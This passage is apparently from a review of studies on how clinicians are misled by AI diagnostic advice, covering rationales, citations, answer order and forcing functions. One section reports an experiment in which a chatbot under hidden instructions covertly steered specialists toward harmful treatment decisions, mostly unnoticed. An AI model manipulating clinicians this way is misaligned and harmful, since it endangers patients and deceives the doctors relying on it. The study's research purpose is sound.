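Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with medical students on the same photographs, a good way to account for the difference in difficulty between the two experiments. They called participants "deferential" if they missed every case the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students.

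The "deferential" label doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who could not have diagnosed the case anyway. A physician who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each case has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing two out of two and a 69% chance of missing three out of three. Most such physicians would be labeled deferential even though they ignored the AI. If students knew less about skin disease, more of them would get the label even if they relied on the AI no more than the physicians did.

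The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. The group was defined by getting cases wrong, so low accuracy was bound to be more common in it. Xu and colleagues take the finding to mean that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead, which may still be true.

### Doctors with more right answers to lose

A Swedish experiment had a much smaller floor effect. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 primary care physicians and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, fluid behind it or an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with the probabilities an AI had supposedly given to each diagnosis but no written reasons. The researchers had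 invented these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

The table covers the three wrong suggestions. The last column follows from Hedman and colleagues' reported ratio of right answers abandoned to right answers kept.

| Clinical experience | Right before advice | Right after advice | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
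| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

Accuracy fell by 20 points among the most experienced physicians, more than in any other group, although Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these physicians. The claim seems to rest on the ratio of right answers given up to right answers kept, which was 0.9 for this group. Hedman and colleagues treat the ratio as a sign of harm only when it is above 1, but at 0.9 these physicians gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept.

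After a wrong suggestion, the most experienced physicians gave up a smaller share of their right answers than students did. The difference was 11 percentage points, which could easily be chance because the physicians had only about 57 right answers and the students about 77. Participants overall gave up 174 of their 322 right answers after a wrong suggestion and kept the other 46%, which is the RSR.

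Some of these changes would have happened without bad advice. People also changed 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them, perhaps because they were unsure or had lost concentration. The three photographs with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest, so people may have been less sure of their first answers. Three images are too few for a precise estimate, but the experiment shows how far experienced doctors' accuracy can fall when it does not start near zero.

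### An AI that steered doctors on purpose

The most striking evidence against the idea that expertise protects clinicians comes from *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026). The study included 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain injury or disease. They worked through cases from this field, making a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions while talking to an AI.

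Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. The model steered them towards correct options under one set and towards harmful options under the other. A panel of experts had agreed on the correct and harmful options in advance.

| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
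| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to make the final decision are not enough to keep clinical use of such systems safe.

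Lack of knowledge can't easily explain these results, since the same physicians made correct decisions 83% of the time with the helpful AI. But the fall from 83% to 25% probably overstates the harm, as in the mammography experiment, because 83% is not their unaided accuracy.

The hostile AI is also a poor model of an ordinary mistake, because it can choose what to mention and adapt its argument over several exchanges to steer the doctor. An AI that has simply got a diagnosis wrong will not conceal evidence on purpose, and the doctor's next question may even lead it to the right answer. The 49% is therefore better evidence of what a persuasive AI could do to experts than of how often they would follow an unintentional error. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the written reasons, because no group received the same harmful recommendations without a conversation.

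All the participants worked in the field, so the study compared specialists with more and less experience, and found no clear benefit from having more. Novices might have done even worse. But the result makes it hard to maintain that a trained doctor will notice when an argument leads to a dangerous conclusion.

### Seniority, knowledge of the task and attitude to AI

"Expertise" in these experiments can mean years in practice or skill at the specific task, and the two often don't match. A dermatologist with 30 years of experience may know less about clots in the lung than a second-year emergency doctor. Attitude to AI is a separate factor, because a doctor can distrust AI without knowing much about the disease.

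There is only weak evidence that seniority itself protects readers. The dermatology preprint's tables show no steady trend with experience, although Columbia DBMI writes that resilience in the study "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Among physicians and students together, the proportion of deferential participants was 16.4 percentage points lower for those with 10–20 years of medical experience than for those with one to three. For those with more than 20 years, it was only 3.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram ratings better than their juniors, but only five very experienced radiologists took part, and their seniority also meant years of practice at reading mammograms.

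The evidence that knowledge of the task protects readers is somewhat better. In the same analysis, people who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be labeled deferential, whether they were physicians or students. Their knowledge may have protected them, but they may also have been labeled deferential less often simply because they got more of the hard cases right.

Knowledge can give a doctor the right answer before the advice arrives, and it can help the doctor see what is wrong with the rationale. Knowing the right answer beforehand is not always enough. The Wuhan students who often knew the right answer but were unsure of it lost more from misleading rationales than the other students did.

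Explanations can also help people who know the task well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% on balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) when the AI explained its predictions, and 79.9% with predictions alone. Thirty-four improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists may have become better at spotting errors or just more willing to accept good predictions.

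Trust in AI predicted deference among lay people in the dermatology study. Each extra point on a four-question trust scale was associated with a 2.8-point rise in the proportion who were deferential. Among physicians, the association was much smaller and not significant. In the Lyndsay syndrome experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug. Participants in the dermatology study filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so following the AI may have led them to report more trust.

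A tendency to stop and think may matter more than trust. Physicians also answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, two people's ages add up to 28 and one is 20 years older than the other. Many people quickly answer that the younger is eight, but the correct answer is four. Each extra point on this test was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point drop in the proportion of deferential physicians. The weakness of the "deferential" label applies here too, because people who do well on puzzles may also be better at diagnosis.

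### What a fair comparison would need

To test whether expertise protects clinicians from misleading rationales, researchers would need at least three groups: senior clinicians who know the task well, junior clinicians who know it well, and senior clinicians who do not. For skin disease, these could be experienced dermatologists, dermatologists near the end of their training, and experienced family doctors. A difference between the first two groups would suggest that seniority matters, while a difference between the first and third would suggest that knowledge of the task matters. Attitudes to AI could vary within every group, so researchers should measure them before anyone sees the AI's answers.

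Within each group, the clinicians should first commit to a diagnosis. Half should then see wrong AI answers alone, and half the same answers with rationales. Researchers could count how many right answers clinicians abandoned and, separately, how often those who were already wrong adopted the AI's wrong answer. If experts abandoned fewer right answers overall, that would show they were better at resisting wrong advice. To show that they were also better at resisting the rationale, adding it would have to make less difference to experts than to non-experts.

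An experiment would need cases that participants can often diagnose. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that specialists with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) were right 74.2% of the time. If clinicians give up 30% of their right answers when wrong advice comes alone and 40% when it comes with a rationale, the experiment would need about 360 right first answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Specialists with that accuracy would provide them in fewer than 500 encounters with wrong advice per condition, while physicians who were right 11.5% of the time would need about 3,100.

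Both estimates are probably too low, partly because an AI tends to make mistakes on cases that people also find difficult. Showing all three groups the same range of cases, and comparing the groups on the ones each clinician got right at first, would be better than giving family doctors easier cases so that they and specialists start with a similar share of right answers. If the cases differed, the rationales would too, and some might be more convincing than others.

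## Citations, comparison cases and stated limits beside the answer

A family doctor who could not diagnose a rash alone might still be able to check an AI's diagnosis against a guideline or a set of labelled photographs. A screen can show these beside the answer, with or without a written rationale. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that verification is a more reliable basis for safe use than explanation.

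Some of the evidence in that paper is weak. It cites Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with heat maps, but clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions without heat maps did slightly worse than those who saw them with heat maps. Experiments that gave people something to check are a better test.

### Cited sources in dermatology

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and links each answer to passages from a textbook and 72 clinical guidelines. One language model searches these texts and, if it finds too little, searches again up to twice. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, receives the ten best passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. Llama-4 Scout is an open model, so a hospital could run it on its own computers.

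In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Twenty of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's choice with up to five cited passages, in which a model had highlighted the relevant sentences. They judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA gave only the letter of its choice, so the physicians apparently had evidence to check but no written argument.

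The counts in the paper imply the following results.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at first | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171) and RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48), so the physicians neither ignored CORA nor simply deferred to it. But they were less accurate than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of these decisions.

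In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of these ended with the right answer, even with the passages available. If physicians had used the passages to work out the answer for themselves, at least a few should have found it.

### When a source seemed to support a wrong answer

The physicians' behaviour differed greatly depending on whether they thought that a passage supported CORA's answer.

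| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on these judgements was reasonable up to a point. Three physicians rated whether the passages for each of 192 questions supported CORA's answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw support, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these percentages imply that at least two physicians also saw support for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, or nearly half.

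Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. For the woman with the clot, the AI might cite a guideline saying that panic attacks cause sudden breathlessness and chest pain. That is true and relevant, but a clot can cause both symptoms too. A doctor who checked the citation would find it accurate and might feel more confident in the wrong diagnosis. In a few cases, the passage may have been right and the exam's answer key out of date.

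The researchers conclude that displaying citations made wrong answers seem well founded. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only an association, because they did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. The physicians judged support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely than those who were sure of it both to see support in a passage and to switch to CORA's. CORA's wrong answers may also have been more plausible on the questions where physicians saw support. Either could explain part of the gap between 34.8% and 92.0% even if the citations had no effect.

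No group saw CORA's answer alone, either. Physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, and they might have given up more or fewer without the passages. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match their topic or contradict them, and with no passages.

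Such an experiment may find a causal effect, since the paper cites earlier research in which citations increased lay people's trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. Developers often want citations to increase trust. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes UroBot, a urology chatbot that provides references and previews of the source text, and presents missing sources as an obstacle to adoption. A hospital should care more about whether doctors reject UroBot's wrong answers.

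The conditions in the CORA experiment were also unusually good for checking. The physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. In practice, busy doctors could skip the passages, and the passages might be worse than those in the experiment.

### Labelled X-rays for comparison

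When an AI interprets a medical image, the evidence beside its answer can be other images. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. When the AI diagnosed a collapsed lung, for example, the screen also displayed four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing a collapsed lung. The doctor could compare them with the patient's X-ray, and a difference might mean the diagnosis was wrong.

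The experiment included 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties, such as emergency medicine and surgery. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They had no AI for three X-rays, saw only the AI's diagnosis for three, could also open a heat map for three, and saw the comparison images for three. The AI was wrong about a third of the time. The design was AI-first, meaning that participants who had AI saw its diagnosis before giving their own.

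| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with comparison images | 69% | 27% |

Comparison images did not help physicians catch the AI's errors. When its diagnosis was wrong, physicians' accuracy was 27% with or without the images. When it was right, their accuracy was five points higher with the images than with the diagnosis alone, but each of these estimates has a margin of error of about 12 points. The paper describes 70% as the method's overall accuracy, but that is the rounded figure for cases where the AI was right. Weighting by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 55% with comparison images and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

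Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because they did about as well as they had without AI. But physicians without AI were right on only 24% of the X-rays that the AI got wrong, so the result has the same floor effect as the experiment with primary care physicians and skin photographs.

The method also has a weakness that a larger experiment would not remove. The four images are good examples of the AI's diagnosis even when that diagnosis is wrong. Fluid around the lung and pneumonia can both appear as a white area at the base of the lung, so four images of pneumonia may convince a doctor that a patient with fluid has pneumonia. Showing images of both conditions would let the doctor compare them, much as Fok and Weld wanted to show the path to every exit of the maze, but someone would still have to decide which alternatives to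 include.

### Evidence with and without a written explanation

CORA's physicians all saw evidence, and nobody in the X-ray experiment saw a written argument. Warren and colleagues compared evidence alone with evidence plus a written explanation. They recruited 208 lay people to judge eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. All participants could open two short evidence documents with one click.

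One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged it false with 31% certainty. One group saw only this verdict and percentage. A second group also saw three numbered points that quoted the documents to justify the verdict, including a passage stating that a windmill on a good site could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less. A third group saw points that explained why the AI was more or less certain, such as where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

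| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations led people to open less of the evidence, but did not clearly change how often they relied on wrong verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the study with further analyses, reports that the differences in overreliance could easily be due to chance (p = .307). The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. Each group made about 276 judgements of wrong verdicts, so the four-point increase in overreliance in the group shown reasons for the verdict has a margin of error of at least eight points.

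The explanations quoted the evidence, so people may have learned enough from the quotations to judge the verdict without opening both documents. This would save time without causing more errors. Quotations might work less well with a long patient record, where a model could quote four accurate sentences and leave out an important finding, such as a swollen calf. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive. They also edited the explanations for consistency, which developers of a product could not do for every answer.

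Explaining why the AI is unsure gives readers more information than hedged wording or a bare percentage. The group that saw these explanations followed the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, and some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing. These explanations deserve a larger test, especially since probabilities shown with an ordinary rationale may have increased harm among the Wuhan students.

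Warren and colleagues write that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully. Every group had this access, so they cannot separate its effect from that of people's own judgement. In a further analysis, participants agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not. But people who distrusted a verdict were probably more likely to consult the evidence, as one participant described doing. The 50% also combines right and wrong verdicts, so it does not show that evidence helped people distinguish between them.

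The experiment shows that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. In earlier studies cited in the paper, people had to follow links to outside websites, and 10–28% followed them, with only about 7% doing so for one set of health questions. A hospital that wants doctors to check a source should therefore show the relevant passage on the same screen. Doctors also need to know where the passage came from. The researchers removed source names, and some participants gave more credence to documents that contained statistics.

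### Telling users where a model fails

A warning about the model's weaknesses might help readers decide which answers to examine closely. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the United Kingdom who had no particular medical expertise. Each person judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Every prediction came with a melanoma risk score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a heat map.

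Before they started, participants saw one of five introductions. The simplest contained no example predictions. Three others each contained two examples, with the AI confident in both, unconfident in both, or confident in only one. The fifth added a warning to the mixed examples, demonstrating that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

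People who saw the warning trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples (average ratings of 0.731 and 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1). They had understood the warning, since they scored higher than the other groups on questions about it. Perhaps the frank disclosure made the developers seem competent, or the longer introduction made the system seem more familiar. The study doesn't show which. The warning group did not differ significantly in trust from people who saw the same mixed examples without a warning, so the warning itself may have had little effect on trust.

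More trust would be appropriate if people had trusted the AI too little, but the results on this point were inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six measures of the model's performance. How well trust matched performance differed between the warning group and the group without examples on only some of these measures. Trust also didn't become more accurate as people worked through the cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

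The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But the AI performed better on some sets than others, so the match would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same ratings. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%.

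The participants never made a diagnosis, so the study measured trust rather than reliance. It also tested a general warning, which is hard to apply to a particular photograph. A doctor who reads that the AI "may make mistakes" has no more reason to doubt a diagnosis of a panic attack than any other diagnosis. A warning that the system often misses clots in patients with a history of panic attacks, shown only for those patients, would be much more useful, but the developer would first have to discover that weakness.

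### What checking costs and how it fails

The methods require different amounts of work. The times below cover the whole task, because none of the experiments measured how much time each method added compared with showing the answer alone. The times for CORA and the X-rays are based on the researchers' estimates of how long the study would take.

| Method | What the reader has to do | Time | How it can mislead |
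|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages (Chanda and colleagues) | Judge whether each passage establishes the answer | About 75–110 seconds a question | A passage fits the topic but not the patient |
| Comparison images (Solomon and colleagues) | Compare the new image with four examples | About a minute an X-ray | The examples are genuine but illustrate the wrong disease |
| Evidence documents (Warren and colleagues) | Read two documents and compare them with the verdict | Under four minutes a claim | The documents are unreliable or incomplete |
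| Stated limits (Ventura and colleagues) | Remember the warning and recognise when it applies | Read once, before the first case | The warning is too general, or omits the relevant weakness |

CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, so at the estimated pace a physician would see a wrong answer every 10 to 15 minutes. With a more accurate system, the physician would have to read more for each error caught.

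Checking a citation is especially unrewarding if the cited page often doesn't support the answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did. Overviews also lacked sources more often for the riskiest questions (17.6%) than for the least risky (6.4%).

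A reader could catch the advice about the bumped head by opening the cited pages. Checking citations protects against unsupported statements, but it may not protect against wrong ones. Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements. Overviews are a search tool for the public. A clinical system that searches only approved guidelines might do better, but its users would still need to ask whether the guideline applies to the patient.

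An invented reference is easier to catch than a genuine guideline that supports the wrong diagnosis, because a reader or a program can search for the publication. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked chatbots to find medical studies and found 23 citations that matched no real publication. About 3% of citations had errors in details such as the year or lead author. Software could catch most of these errors before a doctor saw them.

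How a system selects its evidence may therefore matter more than how much it shows. CORA's physicians saw only the passages the model had listed as the basis for its answer, and the radiologists saw only examples of the AI's own diagnosis. In the fact-checking study, the documents were about the claim and could contradict the verdict. A clinical system could likewise search for the patient's main symptom before searching for a diagnosis. A guideline on panic attacks would probably support the AI's answer for the breathless woman, while one on sudden breathlessness would prompt the doctor to consider a clot and examine her calf.

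## Timing, prompts to check, and training

A hospital can decide when the AI's answer appears, what the doctor must do before accepting it, and what the doctor learns about the system beforehand. For example, a doctor who has examined the breathless woman's calf before seeing the AI's answer is in a better position to reject "panic attack" than one who reads that diagnosis before meeting her. All three choices could reduce overreliance, but they could also make doctors slower to accept good advice.

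### Who answers first

In the skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, half of the conditions were human-first and half were AI-first. People in the AI-first conditions saw the AI's output from the start, then answered again with it hidden, so that everyone made two decisions about each photograph.

Answering before seeing the AI made no clear difference to final accuracy. Physicians who answered first were 2.0 percentage points less accurate than those who saw the AI first (95% confidence interval from 9.1 points worse to 5.0 better). Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate (1.7 worse to 2.6 better).

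Xu and colleagues also compared the share of "deferential" participants, those who missed every case that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw written rationales, this share was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI came first, the largest increase for any format. Xu told Columbia DBMI that rationales shown first "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians. In the preprint, the team calls the results clear evidence for a human-first workflow.

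The statistical evidence is much weaker than that, because with about 20 physicians in each group, 19 percentage points is about four people. The increases in the table are adjusted for participants' characteristics and decision times.

| Output | Lay people: rise in deferential share when AI came first | Physicians: rise in deferential share when AI came first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9.7 points | −0.2 points |
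| Heat map | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Similar images | 9.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Written rationale | 7.4 points | 12.1 points |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For physicians with rationales, the interval runs from a 4.4-point fall to a 28.6-point rise (p = 0.15). The lay estimates are all in the same direction, which suggests that people defer somewhat more when they see the AI first. But the table gives little evidence that order matters more with a rationale than without one, and among lay people the rise was smallest with rationales.

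Hiding the AI's output and asking people to reconsider changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 points among physicians, both well within chance. Some people may have corrected mistakes while others made new ones, but reconsidering after seeing the advice doesn't seem to be a substitute for forming a judgment before seeing it.

Earlier work on medical images found a clearer effect of order. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants looked for abnormalities on X-rays and saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after making a provisional decision. Those who saw the findings from the start were at greater risk of anchoring (staying too close to the first answer they saw). But those who decided first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, even though it was more accurate than they were.

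*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which summarises several such experiments, describes the same trade-off. Deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but experts who decide first also make less use of an AI that outperforms them. People who see the AI first are faster and more confident. In one of the experiments, however, people were 65% more likely to revise their answers when they had decided first, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

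Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion is also far from complete protection. The Swedish physicians and students who classified photographs of eardrums all answered alone first but still gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which pathologists first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of them, the pathologist followed the AI across a threshold of 25%, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 of 560). This is lower than the Swedish figure, but the two can't be compared because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, but estimates made in a hurry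 were further from the truth.

### What fewer changes of mind would cost

The value of human-first order depends on who is usually right when the clinician and the AI disagree. In the invented set of 100 cases from earlier, only the AI was right at first in 20 cases and only the clinician in 10. If committing first made clinicians 10 percentage points less likely to switch in either situation, they would miss two corrections and avoid one harmful switch, so one more patient would end up with a wrong diagnosis.

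In general, if a is the fall in the share of good corrections that clinicians accept and b is the fall in the share of right answers that they give up, the change is worthwhile in this example only if:

10 × b > 20 × a

The measure would have to reduce harmful switching by more than twice as many points as it reduces helpful switching. Clinicians have to become better at telling when to concede a disagreement, because making them more stubborn in general won't achieve that reduction.

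The balance between helpful and harmful switches differs greatly between real systems. In the experiment with CORA, the dermatology system that cited guidelines, physicians made 110 helpful switches and 17 harmful ones. A measure that prevented a tenth of all switches at random would have lost 11 right answers and prevented about two wrong ones. In the pathology study, the same measure would have lost about three right answers and prevented about four wrong ones. A hospital could estimate this balance for its own system by recording doctors' first answers for a few months. It should repeat this when the model changes, because a more accurate model will be right in more of the disagreements. It might still accept some loss in average accuracy if the errors caused by harmful switches were more dangerous than those corrected by helpful ones.

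### Suggestions before the doctor has a theory

Showing advice early could also help. Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these determine which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. A doctor who immediately suspects panic may never ask about the woman's calf. If the AI has only the information the doctor enters, its advice won't take the calf into account either.

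In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested this with 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, asking for information as they went. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had a clot in the lung that resembled a chest infection.

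The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to three groups. One group had no support. The early-support group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, for at least 20 seconds before asking any questions. The late-support group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which diagnoses they had not yet gathered enough information to discount.

GPs were right in 69% of cases with early support, 65% with late support and 63% with no support. Early support was significantly better than none, with about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients (confidence interval: one in nine to one in 146). Late support was not significantly better than none. Early support did not lengthen the search for information, and its benefit did not depend on the GP's experience. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each kind of support with none, and the four-point gap between early and late support is small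 enough that timing may not explain it.

Unlike an AI's diagnosis with five supporting steps, the early lists gave possible diagnoses in random order, without reasons, and favoured none of them. GPs therefore had more possibilities to consider and weren't steered towards one. The lists also always included the right diagnosis, unlike the ranked lists GPT-4 gave the radiologists. The experiment with GPs supports showing a broad list early, but it can't show what happens when the list leaves out the right diagnosis.

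### Two orders with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians the AI's answer before and after they gave their own, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with doctors. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, the AI gave five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before the physician answered. In the other, the physician answered first, and the AI then set its view and the physician's side by side, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

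Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterward. The difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 better for the AI-first group). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that matter most to patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

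This is evidence against asking every doctor to answer first, at least with a good model. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not analyse the AI's mistakes separately, so their study does not show whether doctors rely too much on wrong answers. They did find that advice can do harm. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw the AI in 52 cases and fell in 12.

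Answering first took slightly longer (688 seconds a case compared with 631), but this difference could also have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, an extra 92 seconds each would add up to about half an hour.

The trial also revealed a problem with human-first order that is specific to chatbots. The physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to ignore those answers, but its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of human-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI anchored on what the physician had written. A doctor who typed "panic attack" might get the same diagnosis back and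 mistake it for an independent second opinion.

Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before receiving the doctor's, then hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. That way, the doctor's diagnosis could not influence the AI's answer.

### Advice during the conversation

Some newer systems listen to a consultation and update their advice as it goes on, so neither the clinician nor the system clearly answers first. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, in cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In about half, the screen showed a changing list of diagnoses with brief rationales, and suggested questions to ask and examinations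 to carry out.

Doctors included the right diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The system also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the AI's mistakes on their own. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time with the advice visible and 38.8% with it hidden.

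The 17-point gap may reflect overreliance, but it was not statistically significant (p = .09). Even if it is real, about 70% of the matching errors would have occurred anyway (38.8 ÷ 55.8). That share is high partly because the AI's only input was the conversation. If a doctor asks the breathless woman mostly about stress, the AI gets the same misleading picture as the doctor. Suggested questions could help, since a prompt to ask about leg swelling would add a fact that both were missing.

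Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI. The study included only 13 doctors, and one of its three authors works for the company that makes the system, so an independent trial would be valuable.

### Making people stop before they accept

Doctors used methods to slow their own thinking before AI advice was common. A checklist, a pause to reconsider a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative are all "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

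Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They argued that most people form a general opinion of the AI and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and that they rarely weigh each explanation on its merits. If so, better explanations won't help until something makes people read them.

They recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs of meals. The task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. One group had no AI, and two saw the suggestions immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. The other three groups faced a forcing function:

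- They had to click a button to see the suggestions.
- They had to answer first, and could then revise.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

People in the forcing groups relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than people who saw the explanations immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance the most also got the worst ratings from users. Forcing helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking.

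Each of the three would have a drawback in a hospital. A button works only if doctors press it, and Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of a diagnostic system called Isabel in which junior doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. At that rate, the advice would help or mislead very few doctors. A 30-second wait doesn't discourage doctors from using the advice the way a button does, but they may spend it looking at another screen.

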